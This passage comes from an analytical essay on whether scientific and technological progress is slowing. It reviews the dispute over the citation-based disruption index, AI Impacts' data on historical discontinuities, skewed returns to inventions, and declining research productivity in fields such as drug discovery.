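The most direct evidence would be how well inventions perform before the market affects them. Agronomists could plant new seed varieties from each decade beside the varieties they replaced, in the same soil and weather. If recent varieties improved on their predecessors by as much as earlier ones did, while yields on farms lagged, the problem would be adoption. If the improvements had shrunk, the problem would be the varieties themselves, however many patents breeders received.

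Researchers could also follow inventions of similar technical merit from different decades and record what share of firms used them ten years later. A lower share for the more recent inventions would support the view that ideas now spread more slowly. Comparing countries would help too, because they have access to many of the same inventions but differ in their laws and levels of competition.

Another test is whether the best firms are still improving as fast as they used to. If discovery had become harder, even these firms should have slowed down, whereas if ideas had stopped spreading, they should have kept their pace while others fell behind. The Economic Innovation Group reports that leading firms are doing well and pulling away from the rest, which favours the second explanation. But economists often measure a firm's productivity by its sales, and a dominant firm can increase its sales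 per worker by raising prices. To rule this out, economists would need to compare physical output, such as tonnes of steel per hour of work.

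## Citation evidence on disruptive papers and patents

Patent counts measure how much people invent, but not whether new inventions make older ones irrelevant. Citations may show this, because when a discovery replaces earlier work, later authors should cite the discovery and stop citing what it built on. In 2017, Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith turned this idea into a score called the disruption index, or CD index. The debate over whether breakthroughs are becoming rarer across science is now largely about this index.

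### How the index works

To score a paper, researchers collect every later paper that cites either it or one of its references, usually within five years of its publication. They then count three groups:

- n_I papers cite the scored paper but none of its references.
- n_J papers cite both the scored paper and at least one of its references.
- n_K papers cite at least one of its references but not the scored paper.

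The index is

CD = (n_I − n_J) / (n_I + n_J + n_K)

Suppose that, of ten later papers, five cite only the scored paper, two cite both it and its references, and three cite only its references. The score is (5 − 2) / 10 = 0.3. Scores range from 1, when every later paper cites the scored paper and none of its references, to −1, when every later paper cites both. The same formula works for patents.

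The index measures whether new work displaces old work, which is only one way to make a breakthrough. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62, because biologists no longer needed rival models such as Linus Pauling's triple helix. Walter Kohn and Lu Sham's 1965 paper on calculating electronic structure scores −0.22, because physicists who used its method kept citing the theorems it was based on. Both papers contributed to Nobel prizes, so a low score does not mean a small advance.

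When a database lists no references for a paper, the paper scores 1 as soon as one later paper cites it. With no listed references for later papers to cite, n_J and n_K are both zero, so the score is n_I / n_I, which is undefined until the first citation. An editorial with no listed references and one citation therefore scores higher than the paper that reported the structure of DNA.

### The reported decline

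Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Funk published the best-known results from the index in *Nature* in 2023. They analysed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. Their main analysis of papers used about 25 million from Web of Science, a commercial database, and they repeated it on 20 million from four other collections. The table gives the fields with the smallest and largest percentage falls.

| Field | Period | Average score at start | Average score at end | Fall |
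|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers, social sciences | 1945–2010 | 0.52 | 0.04 | 91.9% |
| Papers, physical sciences | 1945–2010 | 0.36 | 0 | 100% |
| Patents, computers and communications | 1980–2010 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 78.7% |
| Patents, drugs and medical | 1980–2010 | 0.38 | 0.03 | 91.5% |

Disruption scores fell fastest in the early years, and patent scores began to level off between 2000 and 2005. The decline also appeared among Nobel-winning papers and in leading journals, so more low-quality research could not explain it.

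The 2023 study found that the number of highly disruptive papers and patents stayed nearly constant from year to year, although the fields that produced them kept changing. Average disruptiveness fell because the number of less disruptive papers and patents grew so much. The study also questioned whether science was running out of easy discoveries, since different fields would be unlikely to run out at similar rates. This is a fair argument against exhaustion as the only cause, but a flaw shared by all the data would also produce similar declines in every field.

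"Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time" also examined the wording of titles, to avoid relying on citations alone. The number of different words divided by the total number of words fell by 76.5% to 88% for papers, depending on the field. But this ratio tends to fall as the number of titles grows, because common words recur. Milojević avoided this problem by using equal-sized samples of titles, and found no such fall before about 2005.

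### Entries with no recorded references

One chart in the 2023 study accidentally left out 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents, all with a score of exactly 1. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, traced the omission to a bug in plotting software that dropped the highest values. The missing entries made up only 4–5% of the data, but the yearly averages included them. When Holst and colleagues removed them, the decline almost disappeared for papers and shrank substantially for patents.

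A small share of papers with no recorded references can greatly raise the average score. Suppose that 20% of the papers from an early year have no recorded references and score 1, while the rest average 0.03. The overall average is 0.22. If only 2% of the papers from a later year lack recorded references and the rest still average 0.03, the overall average is 0.05, a fall of more than three-quarters without any change in the research.

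To check whether such entries really cited nothing, Holst and colleagues opened the original documents of 100 papers and 100 patents, chosen at random from those with a score of 1 and no recorded references. Of these, 93 papers and 98 patents did cite earlier work. The papers came from SciSciNet, a free database, because Web of Science is not open to everyone. In SciSciNet, a statistical model explained 15% of the variation in papers' scores. Adding a variable for having no recorded references raised this to 95%. Holst and colleagues concluded that the decline in scores mostly reflected improvements in record-keeping.

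*Nature* published their critique on 12 August 2026, nearly three years after they submitted it. Its title had become more cautious. VUB, the Brussels university where Holst works, gives it as "Dataset artefacts can partially drive the measured decline in disruption". The university still says that almost the whole decline disappears after correction, but adds that this does not show that science is becoming more groundbreaking.

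### The reply

Park, Leahey and Funk, who wrote the 2023 study, replied in *Nature* the same day. In a preprint of their response, *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025), they applied the critics' model to the study's data. After allowing for entries without references, they found that scores still fell by 0.082 for papers between 1945 and 2010, and by 0.155 for patents between 1980 and 2010.

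The remaining decline for papers is roughly a sixth to a quarter of the original one, in which scores fell by 0.48 in the social sciences and 0.36 in the physical sciences. This comparison is inexact because the model also adjusts for changes such as larger teams. INSEAD, the business school where Park works, calls the remaining decline large because it equals the gap between the average paper, which scores 0.040, and the average paper by a Nobel laureate, which scores 0.131. That gap is small on a scale from −1 to 1, so it mainly shows how little the index separates Nobel-winning work from ordinary work. Park and colleagues also point out that a change of 0.082 would lift the median paper to the 93rd percentile, but this is because most papers have almost the same score.

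The two teams also disagree about a test with shuffled citations, which keeps each paper's number of references and citations but randomly reassigns which paper cites which. Holst and colleagues found that scores declined in these random networks too. Park and colleagues reply that this decline is expected, because shuffling leaves n_K almost unchanged. When they drop n_K from the formula, scores fall in the real network and stay flat in the shuffled one. But the shuffled scores had little room to change, because almost no paper in a huge random network cites both another paper and one of its references, so n_J is nearly zero and the score is nearly 1 in every year. A more useful version of the test adjusts each paper's real score for its shuffled score. The decline for papers is then 0.044, about half the decline that remained in Holst and colleagues' model.

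Park and colleagues' criticism of SciSciNet is stronger. They matched about half of the critics' papers to Web of Science and classified 20% of the matches as something other than research. The entries included 456 *For Dummies* guides and several children's books, which have no references because such books rarely do. Between 1945 and 2010, non-research material fell from 40% to 8% of the journal items in the critics' data. This change in what the database contained explains much of its fall in entries without references. The 20% figure is probably too high, though, because it includes 1.5 million books and conference items, and conference papers are often research.

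They also looked up the 100 papers that the critics had checked by hand. Web of Science contained 48 of them and listed references for all but three, which the 2023 study had excluded. The hand check therefore shows that SciSciNet is missing many references, but it provides little evidence about Web of Science. It also does not explain why the decline in the Web of Science data almost vanished when the critics removed the papers with a score of 1. Park and colleagues object that this removed some papers that did have references, as well as a few landmark papers that truly had none, such as those presenting the first clinical description of autism and the invention of holography.

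The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all* reports a further dispute over whether the critics reconstructed the Web of Science data correctly. Outsiders cannot easily settle this because the data are not public.

For patents, the disagreement is mostly about what counts as a reference. Park and colleagues rechecked the critics' 100 patents and found only one citation that their own rules should have included. Those rules exclude foreign patents, patent applications and scientific papers. But an inventor who cites a German patent and a journal article is still building on earlier work, so a score of 1 is misleading even when the database contains no error.

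### Patents cut off at 1976

The patent data have a more serious problem, because the 2023 study counted citations only to patents granted from 1976 onwards, when machine-readable records begin. *Is There a Secular Decline in Disruptive Patents?* (Macher, Rutzer and Weder, 2023) gives the example of US patent 4,181,011, granted in 1980. It cites 13 patents from 1958 to 1974, but in the study's data it cites none. A patent granted in 2003 loses far fewer references, because most of the inventions it builds on are recent. Early patents therefore look much more disruptive than later ones.

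With the cut-off, the average score falls from 0.39 in 1980 to 0.05 in 2010. When Macher and colleagues restored the older citations, it fell only from 0.09 to 0.05. The cut-off therefore accounts for

(0.34 − 0.04) / 0.34 ≈ 88%

of the reported decline. They confirmed this by moving the cut-off to 1986 and then to 1996. Each time, scores started high just after the new cut-off and dropped steeply. The distortion was greatest for mechanical inventions, which often build on old patents, and smallest for information technology.

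This is the most convincing of the criticisms, because Macher and colleagues found the missing citations and put them back. It also undermines the decline of 0.155 that Park and colleagues report in their reply, since they used the same patent data. Park and colleagues' model allows for patents with no recorded references, but not for a 1980 patent that is missing nine out of ten of its references.

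Macher and colleagues also corrected an error in the opposite direction. Leaving out citations to published patent applications, which American patents have been able to cite since late 2000, made recent patents look too disruptive. With both corrections, the average disruption score declined slightly until 2005 and has been roughly stable since. The number of patents scoring above 0.75 more than doubled between 1980 and 2016, but annual patent grants grew about fivefold, so the share of highly disruptive patents may still have fallen.

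### Longer reference lists

A change in citing habits would make old and new papers incomparable even if the records were perfect. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024) report in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* that the average article in *Nature* had 7 references in 1970, 24 in 2000 and 51 in 2020.

A longer reference list raises n_K, because more later papers cite at least one of the sources, and this moves the score toward zero. In the earlier example with ten later papers, the score falls from 0.3 to 3/30 = 0.1 if another 20 papers cite only the references. A single very famous reference can have the same effect. Watson and Crick's paper cited six earlier works, while the 2001 paper on the human genome cited 452 and has a score of −0.017. The difference between their scores partly reflects the lengths of their reference lists.

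A larger n_K pulls a score towards zero but cannot turn a positive score negative. Longer reference lists can, because they also make it more likely that a later author who cites a paper will cite one of its sources too. Suppose each source has an independent 3% chance of appearing in such an author's list. With 7 sources, the chance that at least one appears is 1 − 0.97^7, or about 19%. With 51 sources, it is about 79%. The typical score would change from clearly positive to clearly negative even if scientists were as original as before. Real citations are not independent, so the true effect is probably smaller, but in the same direction.

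To test their claim that longer reference lists reduce measured disruption, Petersen and colleagues compared two kinds of article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* from 2011 to 2015. One appeared in print and online, while the other was longer and appeared only online. The two were otherwise nearly alike, and the comparison supported the claim. They then analysed 7.8 million articles from 1995 to 2015, controlling for citing habits. Measured disruption changed so little over time that they considered the trend noise, though it rose slightly from 2005 to 2015.

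Wu and colleagues object that this period begins after the steepest part of the decline. They add that Petersen and colleagues excluded articles with fewer than ten references or more than 1,000 citations, which may have removed some of the most disruptive work. Both objections are reasonable, so this analysis cannot rule out a real decline between 1945 and 1995. However, citing habits also changed during those decades. A companion paper, *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2023), concludes that the index is unsuitable for comparing different periods.

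The regression in the reply controls for the number of references, but it assumes that each extra reference changes the score by the same amount. In the formula, each extra reference matters less as the score approaches zero, so longer reference lists could still cause some of the remaining decline.

### Whether the index measures innovation

Larrègue and Gingras (2026) argue in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* that better data would not fix the index. They say nobody has established why scientists cite one paper and not another, so a change in citations shows only that scientists are citing differently. A paper cited by three later papers, two of which cite none of its sources, scores (2 − 1) / 3 = 0.33, yet nobody would call it a major breakthrough.

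Larrègue and Gingras's best evidence comes from country data that Cui and colleagues used in a 2026 *Science* paper on ageing scientists. Iraq and Nigeria had the largest shares of papers with disruption scores above zero, at 57.5% and 56%. The share was 34.3% in India and 26.9% in China, although Chinese, Iraqi and Nigerian researchers had been publishing for about the same length of time. It is unlikely that Iraqi scientists make twice as many breakthroughs as Chinese ones, and Larrègue and Gingras suggest that researchers in small or poorly funded systems cite differently, perhaps by replacing international references with local ones.

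The example of three citations is less damaging, because random quirks in individual papers largely cancel out across millions of them. Differences in citing habits between whole groups remain, and if they can make Iraq's papers appear far more disruptive than China's, they can also make papers from 1950 appear more disruptive than those from 2010.

Some evidence suggests that the index does measure disruption. Nobel-winning papers score higher than average, and 37 landmark patents averaged 0.270, compared with 0.123 for all patents. But Nobel-winning papers also tend to be older, and older papers score higher regardless of merit. Larrègue and Gingras cite work by Leibel and colleagues, who found that disruption scores did not match researchers' own assessments of how groundbreaking their papers were. The index may still be useful for comparing papers from the same field and year, where citing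 habits are similar.

### An inventory of 105 studies

INSEAD's statement on the reply says that more than 100 "independent studies" have now documented the decline. This refers to an inventory by Wu and four colleagues, including Park, Leahey and Funk. They collected 1,587 works that cited any of four influential papers on disruption, added others by hand, and kept the 105 with evidence on trends over time. They coded 96 of these as showing a decline and the other nine as showing increases, stable trends or a mixed pattern.

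The number of these studies overstates how much independent evidence there is. They include the 2023 paper itself, its authors' reply to critics, and the 2017 paper that introduced the index. Many others use the same few databases and versions of the same formula, so they share the same flaws. The inventory also counts the critique by Holst and colleagues as evidence of decline, because a small decline remained in their model. Some entries don't measure a trend in disruption. One found that papers by generalists were more disruptive and that generalists had become less common, which the inventory counts as evidence of falling disruption.

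Studies that do not use citations deserve more weight because they avoid the problems with references. Bowen and colleagues analysed the text of American patents and found that their disruptive potential had fallen by 2010 to about a quarter of its peak. The text-based count of breakthrough patents described in the last section rose and fell instead, so the result depends on how researchers measure originality. Others found that originality declined in car models, mobile phones, Brazilian forró songs and Japanese woodblock prints. Changes in music are weak evidence about physics, however, and a company's first phones may look disruptive mainly because there were few earlier phones to resemble.

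Disruption did not decline steadily in every field. It rose in fetal surgery, and in AI research it fell until 2014 and then rose as deep learning took over. A study of 175 fields by Singh and colleagues found that disruption was highest when a field was new and faded as it matured. Wu and colleagues argue that a purely mechanical error would not produce such a pattern. This is a good reason to think the index captures something real, although new fields also have fewer earlier papers to cite, which could raise their scores. If the pattern is real, it fits the idea that breakthroughs become rarer within individual fields while new fields open.

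### A smaller share or a smaller number

Li and colleagues' study of 41 million papers, mentioned in the first section, found that the share of disruptive papers fell while the number of highly disruptive ones stayed level. The share with a positive disruption score fell from nearly 50% in 1965 to under 20% in 2020, a factor of about 2.5. The number of papers published each year grew by much more than that, so the number with positive scores must have risen.

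The evidence that the number of highly disruptive papers and patents has not fallen is stronger than the evidence that their share has. Missing references exaggerate how many early papers were highly disruptive, and longer reference lists make later papers look less disruptive. Correcting either problem would raise recent counts relative to older ones, so a count that looks level may actually have risen, as Macher and colleagues found for patents. However, databases also cover more journals than they used to, which inflates recent counts of papers.

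Some decline in the share of disruptive work probably remains after these corrections, but it is much smaller than the 2023 study reported, and its size is uncertain. A falling share is also a poor guide to whether discovery has become harder. If scientists begin to split each project into three papers and only one of the three is disruptive, the share falls by two-thirds even though they discover as much as before.

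Dividing the number of highly disruptive papers by research effort avoids this problem. If the number has stayed roughly level while effort has grown many times over, the average researcher now produces fewer of them. This matches the fall in research productivity in chips and crops, and Kortum's model, in which a growing workforce finds new bests at a constant rate. But if corrected counts of highly disruptive papers had grown as fast as research effort, there would be no citation evidence that breakthroughs are getting harder to find.

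## How rare large advances are

Citations show how scientists respond to a discovery, but not how much it improves performance. Records of performance, such as the speed of ships or the power of explosives, show this more directly. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, collected such records to find out how often a technology leaps ahead of its past trend. The group calls such a leap a discontinuity and measures it in years. Grace (2020) summarised the results in *Discontinuous progress in history*.

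### Years ahead of trend

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains the measure with an example. A technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year. A new version now reaches 800. At the old rate, those 200 units would have taken 100 years, but they took five, so the new version is 95 years ahead of trend. The researchers recorded any jump of at least ten years and classed jumps of at least 100 years as large.

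Explosives before and after 1945 give an extreme result. The relative effectiveness of an explosive is the number of kilograms of TNT that would do the same job as one kilogram of it. Gunpowder scored about 0.5 in the year 800, and the best chemical explosive of 1942 scored about 1.85. The yearly growth rate over those 1,142 years was

ln(1.85 / 0.5) / 1,142 ≈ 0.00115

or a little over 0.1%. The atomic bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki scored about 4,500, even counting the weight of its casing. At the old rate, that increase would have taken

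ln(4,500 / 1.85) / 0.00115 ≈ 6,800 years

AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* rounds this to seven thousand. The calculation assumes that explosives had been improving by a constant percentage each year. If they had been improving by a constant amount, the same bomb would be 3.8 million years ahead. The jump is enormous either way, but the exact number of years means little because it depends so heavily on the assumed trend.

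A small gain also looks large when the trend is slow. The spire of Rouen Cathedral, completed in 1876, was about four metres taller than any other freestanding structure at the time, which put it 307 years ahead of trend. In 1957, pellets fired from a rocket travelled more than 600 times as high as any earlier object, but they were only 35 years ahead of trend because altitude records were already rising fast.

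Many jumps also came from patchy data. Two obscure eighteenth-century cotton gins seem more than a thousand years ahead of their time, perhaps only because nobody recorded the machines in between. A researcher therefore judged, without a formal rule, whether each earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to fall outside any plausible continuation of it, and called the jumps that passed "robust". Of the 39 large discontinuities, 14 passed. These came from ten events, because some events affected several trends.

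| Year | Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | about 8,500 |
| 1858 | The steamship *Great Eastern* | Size of ships | about 400 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun | Altitude | 227 |
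| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Length of span | 132 |
| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Explosive power per kilogram | about 7,000 |
| 1957 | Intercontinental missile | Speed of crossing with a weapon | about 500 |
| 1987 | A ceramic superconductor | Highest working temperature | 140 |

### Jumps that hide steady progress

Before 1919, ocean liners were the fastest way to cross the Atlantic. The record stood at about 26 knots and had risen by only 0.22 knots a year since the 1840s. John Alcock and Arthur Brown then flew across at an average of 106 knots, about four times as fast.

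Aircraft became faster gradually, but their speed did not count towards the Atlantic record until they had a range of about 1,600 miles. As Grace points out, the Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 could already fly at about the speed of the best liners, but not far. Between 1903 and 1919, the top speed of aircraft rose from roughly 26 knots to at least 106, or about five knots a year. When aircraft could finally cross the ocean, all 16 years of progress entered the record on one day. At the 0.22 knots a year that ships had gained, the same increase would have taken more than three centuries.

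AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) found only one jump in the airspeed record between 1903 and 1976, in 1956, that equaled more than ten years of progress at the previous rate.

The 1957 missile had to cause a jump in speed for a similar reason. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so its range depends on its speed. To cross even the narrowest part of the Atlantic, it must travel at about 7,000 knots, and the fastest aircraft crossing until then was at 288 knots. Grace suggests that someone who watched rockets improve could have predicted this jump years in advance.

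Other jumps happened because someone decided to build something huge, and they owe more to willingness to spend than to new knowledge. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and nobody built a larger one for forty years, but it never filled its cargo holds and lost money for years. The Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris from 75 miles away, gave up accuracy and explosive power for range. After the Egyptians finished their tallest pyramid, nobody built anything taller for almost four thousand years.

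Nuclear weapons and the ceramic superconductor are better examples of discovery. Nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones, so no series of better chemical explosives could have led to the bomb. The superconductor worked at 93 kelvin, and its family of materials surprised physicists because the accepted theory seemed to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin.

### How the choice of measure changes the answer

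The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words. At that rate, a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. The cable was therefore two thousand years ahead of trend only for short messages.

The first nuclear weapons were not clearly cheaper than TNT for the same explosive power. AI Impacts estimates, in 2014 dollars, that a ton of TNT cost about $10,400, while the same explosive power from one more atomic bomb in 1946 cost $16,800. With the cost of developing the bomb included, the nuclear figure rises to about $111,000. The comparison favors TNT, because its price leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb, but even so there is no sign of a large drop in cost. Nuclear explosives later became far cheaper, at roughly $400 per ton of TNT equivalent in a 2013 American plan.

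Measures that are closer to what users want seem to jump less often. Trends in a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, while trends in how well a product does its job, such as how much cotton a worker can clean in a day, averaged 0.3. This fits the idea that engineers can often improve one feature a lot by sacrificing others. But only six trends measured how well a product does its job, and several of the single-feature trends overlapped, since a huge ship sets records for both weight and capacity.

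Fame is also an unreliable guide, because a discovery can matter a great deal without causing a jump in any measure that historians have recorded. Penicillin caused no sudden drop in syphilis deaths or cases. The previous drug worked about as well when patients took it, but was much more unpleasant. AlexNet, the 2012 program that convinced many researchers of the power of neural networks, was only a few years ahead of a short trend in image recognition.

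### Why the count overstates how common jumps are

AI Impacts investigated 38 trends (the introduction to Grace's summary gives 37) and found at least one large robust discontinuity in twelve of them, or 32%. The researchers deliberately looked for jumps, so this share can't be applied to technologies in general. They collected about ninety suggestions, partly by offering a reward for examples and by searching for images of abrupt graphs, then favoured cases that looked promising and had good data.

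Asking people to suggest trends could overstate how common large jumps are, because jumps are memorable. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 trends contain a large jump, and that people suggest 40 of those 50 but only 85 of the other 950. Of the 125 trends suggested, 32% would have a large jump, compared with 5% of all 1,000.

AI Impacts calls its result a loose upper bound because it looked for jumps on purpose. Missing data could hide some jumps, and the group examined some trends for only part of their history, but these errors probably lower the count less than the deliberate search raised it. To estimate the true rate, researchers would need to start from a list of technologies compiled for another reason.

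Large jumps were rare even in this sample, and an average trend had one per thousand years. Four of the ten events come from measures of speed across the Atlantic, so the ten provide less evidence than ten independent cases would.

### A few inventions hold most of the value

An invention can also count as large if it earns far more than others. In *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, Scherer and Harhoff (2000) examined eight data sets on the returns from inventions and innovations. The top 10% earned between 48% and 93% of the total returns, depending on the data set.

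The economist Ariel Pakes estimated the value of European patents from their renewal fees. Owners must pay these fees to keep a patent in force, so those who pay presumably expect it to earn more than the fee. *Apportioning value in patent portfolio license and sale agreements* reports his 1986 results. The top 10% of patents held 69% of the total value in France, 56% in the United Kingdom and 47% in Germany, while the bottom half held 2%, 3% and 7%, respectively. The average French patent in the top tenth was worth almost 190 times as much as the average one in the bottom half.

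These patents are mostly from the 1950s to the 1970s. Renewal fees are also little guide to the value of the very best patents, because owners renew all of them for as long as they can. New drugs show a similar pattern, though. Henry Grabowski and colleagues estimated in 2002 that the top tenth of drugs introduced in America in the early 1990s produced about half of the total value.

Citations are also distributed unequally among scientific papers. The average number differs widely between fields, but Filippo Radicchi and two colleagues found in 2008 that dividing each paper's citations by the average for its field and year removes most of this difference. The rescaled counts roughly follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve. With their estimated variance of about 1.3, the top tenth of papers receive about 44% of all citations, and the median paper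 receives about half the average. This distribution is common, but later researchers found fields that do not fit it.

Such inequality can arise without any extraordinary discoveries. Suppose that an invention's value depends on ten independent factors, such as timing, manufacturing cost and market size, and that each is equally likely to double the value or halve it. Only 5.5% of inventions get at least eight doublings, but they account for 68% of the total value, even though no single factor more than doubles an invention's value.

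Market value also seems to vary much more than technical quality. If value has a Pareto tail with exponent α, the share held by the top tenth is

0.1^(1 − 1/α)

Scherer and Harhoff's range of 48% to 93% then requires an α between about 1.5 and 1.03. The productivity estimates used in Kortum's model of patents imply an α above 10, which would give the top tenth less than 13% of the total. The two kinds of data are not strictly comparable, but a large gap between them is plausible, because a slightly better drug can take most of a market from its rival, and a small saving in a huge industry can be worth more than a brilliant invention in a tiny one.

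This inequality makes results hard to predict for anyone who funds research. A funder of ten independent projects has a 35% chance that none will be in the top tenth. Funding more projects reduces the risk, but Scherer and Harhoff found that considerable risk remains even in a large portfolio. A Pareto tail with α below 2 would explain this, because its variance is infinite and a single success can outweigh all the other projects together.

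### Improvements that add up

Studies of individual industries find a larger role for small steps. *Invention and Innovation in the Petroleum Refining Industry* (Enos, 1962) traces the history of cracking, which splits the heavy molecules in oil to make gasoline. It separates the gains from introducing a new process from the later gains, as engineers improved it, built larger plants and learned to run them better. The table shows the hours of labour needed to produce enough gasoline for 100,000 ton-miles of transport.

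| Process | When introduced | After improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Burton | 56.0 (1913) | 9.1 (1922) |
| Tube and Tank | 12.3 (1922) | 4.4 (1938) |
| Houdry | 4.7 (1938) | not available |
| Fluid | 0.8 (1942) | 0.4 (1955) |

Labour per unit of output fell 140-fold. Improvements to the Burton, Tube and Tank, and Fluid processes account for a factor of about 34 (6.2 × 2.8 × 2), and switching from one process to the next accounts for the remaining factor of about 4. On a logarithmic scale, the improvements contributed about 72% of the progress. Two of the three new processes at first needed slightly more labour than the improved versions of the ones they replaced.

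Labour use fell more than that of any other input, so the labour figure overstates the overall gain. Fuel use fell 14-fold, raw material use fourfold and capital use 2.5-fold. But Enos concluded that, for inputs in general, improving a process seemed to save more than replacing it.

The Fluid process was the only replacement that greatly reduced labour, but *Evaluation of Improvements in Petroleum Refining Technology* describes it as no more profitable in 1942 than existing processes. Realising its potential took fifty years of improvements, none as brilliant as the original idea.

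Other factories have made large gains without a new process. *Small steps for workers, a giant leap for productivity* describes a steel mill that doubled its output in 12 years while making the same product around the clock with almost the same equipment. New investment explained about 15% of the increase and a bonus scheme about 18%. Most of the rest seems to have come from workers trying small changes and keeping those that helped. Using thirty years of detailed cost records from DuPont's rayon plants, Hollander (1965) likewise found in *The Sources of Increased Efficiency* that changes in technique accounted for a very high proportion of the productivity gains.

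Small improvements still depend on the inventions that make them possible. Refiners had to shut down a Burton unit every day or so to clean it, and only a different design could run continuously. Enos's figures also cannot show how far the Burton process might have improved, because refiners stopped working on it when better processes arrived.

### Two ways of counting the same progress

Inventions can be very unequal in value even when most progress comes from small steps. Suppose 100 firms each try to develop a new process for a different product, each of which costs $100 a ton to make. Ninety firms fail. The other ten each cut the cost to $80, and their engineers then make 50 small improvements that each lower the remaining cost by 2%, bringing it to about $29. Ten percent of the projects produced all the savings, but only $20 of the $71 that each successful firm saves per ton came from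 the new process. The other $51 came from the small improvements.

Patent data would mostly record the new processes, because firms rarely patent a minor adjustment to a machine, and factory records would mostly show the adjustments. An investor choosing between the 100 projects needs to know how unequal they are, while a manager forecasting next year's costs needs to know how fast small improvements are coming. The distinction also matters for judging lumpiness, the degree to which progress comes from a few large advances, and therefore how far one project could get ahead of the rest.

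In an average trend in the AI Impacts data, large robust jumps made up 1.4% of new data points but contributed 14% of total progress, so each was worth about ten ordinary points. The other 86% came from smaller steps and from jumps too small or too doubtful to count as large and robust, even though the researchers had chosen trends they expected to jump.

That 14% may understate what the large jumps made possible. Grace found a sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before the ceramic of 1987 and by 5.7 kelvin a year afterward, as researchers tested similar materials. Those later gains could be counted as small steps or credited to the 1987 breakthrough that led to them.

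## Fields that were completed, slowed down or restarted

Superconductor research sped up after the 1987 ceramic, but other fields have ended or slowed for decades. Anatomists, for example, have found all the major human organs. Ivar Sandström described the last, the parathyroid gland, in 1880. *Quantifying the Ease of Scientific Discovery* (Arbesman, 2009) cites this as a field that ran out of discoveries, then measures how quickly three unfinished searches have become harder.

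### Searching a fixed stock

Arbesman chose minor planets, mammals and chemical elements because it is fairly clear what counts as a discovery in each. He used size to estimate how easy each discovery was, since large asteroids and animals are easier to spot than small ones, while heavy elements tend to be rare or unstable. He then fitted an exponential curve to the average size of each year's discoveries.

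| Discoveries | Measure of ease | Yearly fall | Time to halve | Variation the curve explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor planets, 1802–2008 | Diameter | 2.5% | 28 years | 93% |
| Mammals, 1760–2003 | Body weight | 2.6% | 27 years | 31% |
| Elements, 1669–2006 | 1 / atomic weight | 0.75% | 93 years | 35% |

Even as discoveries became harder to make, scientists kept finding about 250 mammal species and four elements per decade, and the number of known minor planets grew almost exponentially. Arbesman argues that growing scientific effort offset the increasing difficulty, much as it did for computer chips.

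Atomic weight, Arbesman's measure of how hard an element is to find, is a poor guide to difficulty. Ancient goldsmiths worked with gold, which has an atomic weight of 197, but nobody found technetium, which is half as heavy, until 1937, because it has no stable form. The measure also understates how much the effort has grown. By that measure, element 117 was only about nine times as hard to find as phosphorus, which one man found in his urine. To make the berkelium for element 117, technicians irradiated a target in a nuclear reactor for about 250 days and spent another 90 extracting 22 milligrams. Physicists then bombarded the berkelium for 150 days and detected six atoms of the new element.

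The list of elements from hydrogen to uranium is provably complete. In 1913 Henry Moseley showed that an element's atomic number, which is always a whole number, can be determined from its X-rays. Chemists could then see that exactly seven elements in that range were missing, and they found the last one in 1945. Nobody knows how many elements are possible beyond uranium.

*A Coupon-Collector Model of Machine-Aided Discovery* (2017) explains why discoveries from a fixed stock level off. Suppose a collector draws cards at random from a set of 100, putting each one back. A faster collector completes the set sooner but still finds only 100 different cards. After finding k different cards, the collector needs an average of 100/(100 − k) draws to find a new one. The first takes one draw, the 51st takes two and the last takes 100. Half the set takes about 69 draws, but the whole set takes about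 519.

In many searches, this levelling-off has not begun. *New Species in the Old World* analysed 125,854 European animal species described since 1758. Europe has had more taxonomists for longer than anywhere else, yet they now describe over four times as many species a year as they did two centuries ago. Better tools for telling similar species apart have outweighed the growing scarcity, and the data don't allow an estimate of how many species there are in total. But the number described per person can fall even while the yearly total rises. *Progress in the discovery of amphipod crustaceans* cites studies showing that the number of species described per author has fallen for decades, while a growing number of taxonomists has kept up the pace of discovery.

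### New drugs per research dollar

Nobody has calculated how many useful drugs are possible, so drug research has no known limit, but it has become far more expensive. In 2012 Jack Scannell and three colleagues published *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*, which Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 2* summarises. They found that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research had halved about every nine years since 1950, after correcting for inflation. Over sixty years, this compounds to a fall of

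2^(60/9) ≈ 100

Scannell and his colleagues called the trend Eroom's law, after "Moore" spelled backwards. In a later essay for the OECD, Scannell contrasts it with the progress in drug research tools, some of which improved as fast as computer chips, while DNA sequencing improved faster.

Eroom's law would predict that drug research productivity fell about 17-fold between 1970 and 2007. Bloom and colleagues estimate an 11-fold fall over the same years, which is smaller partly because they adjusted spending for wages instead of prices.

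The 2012 paper proposes four main causes:

- New drugs have to improve on a growing collection of old ones, many of which are now cheap.
- Regulators demand more evidence after each safety scandal and rarely relax their requirements later.
- Companies added staff and projects without checking carefully whether they paid off.
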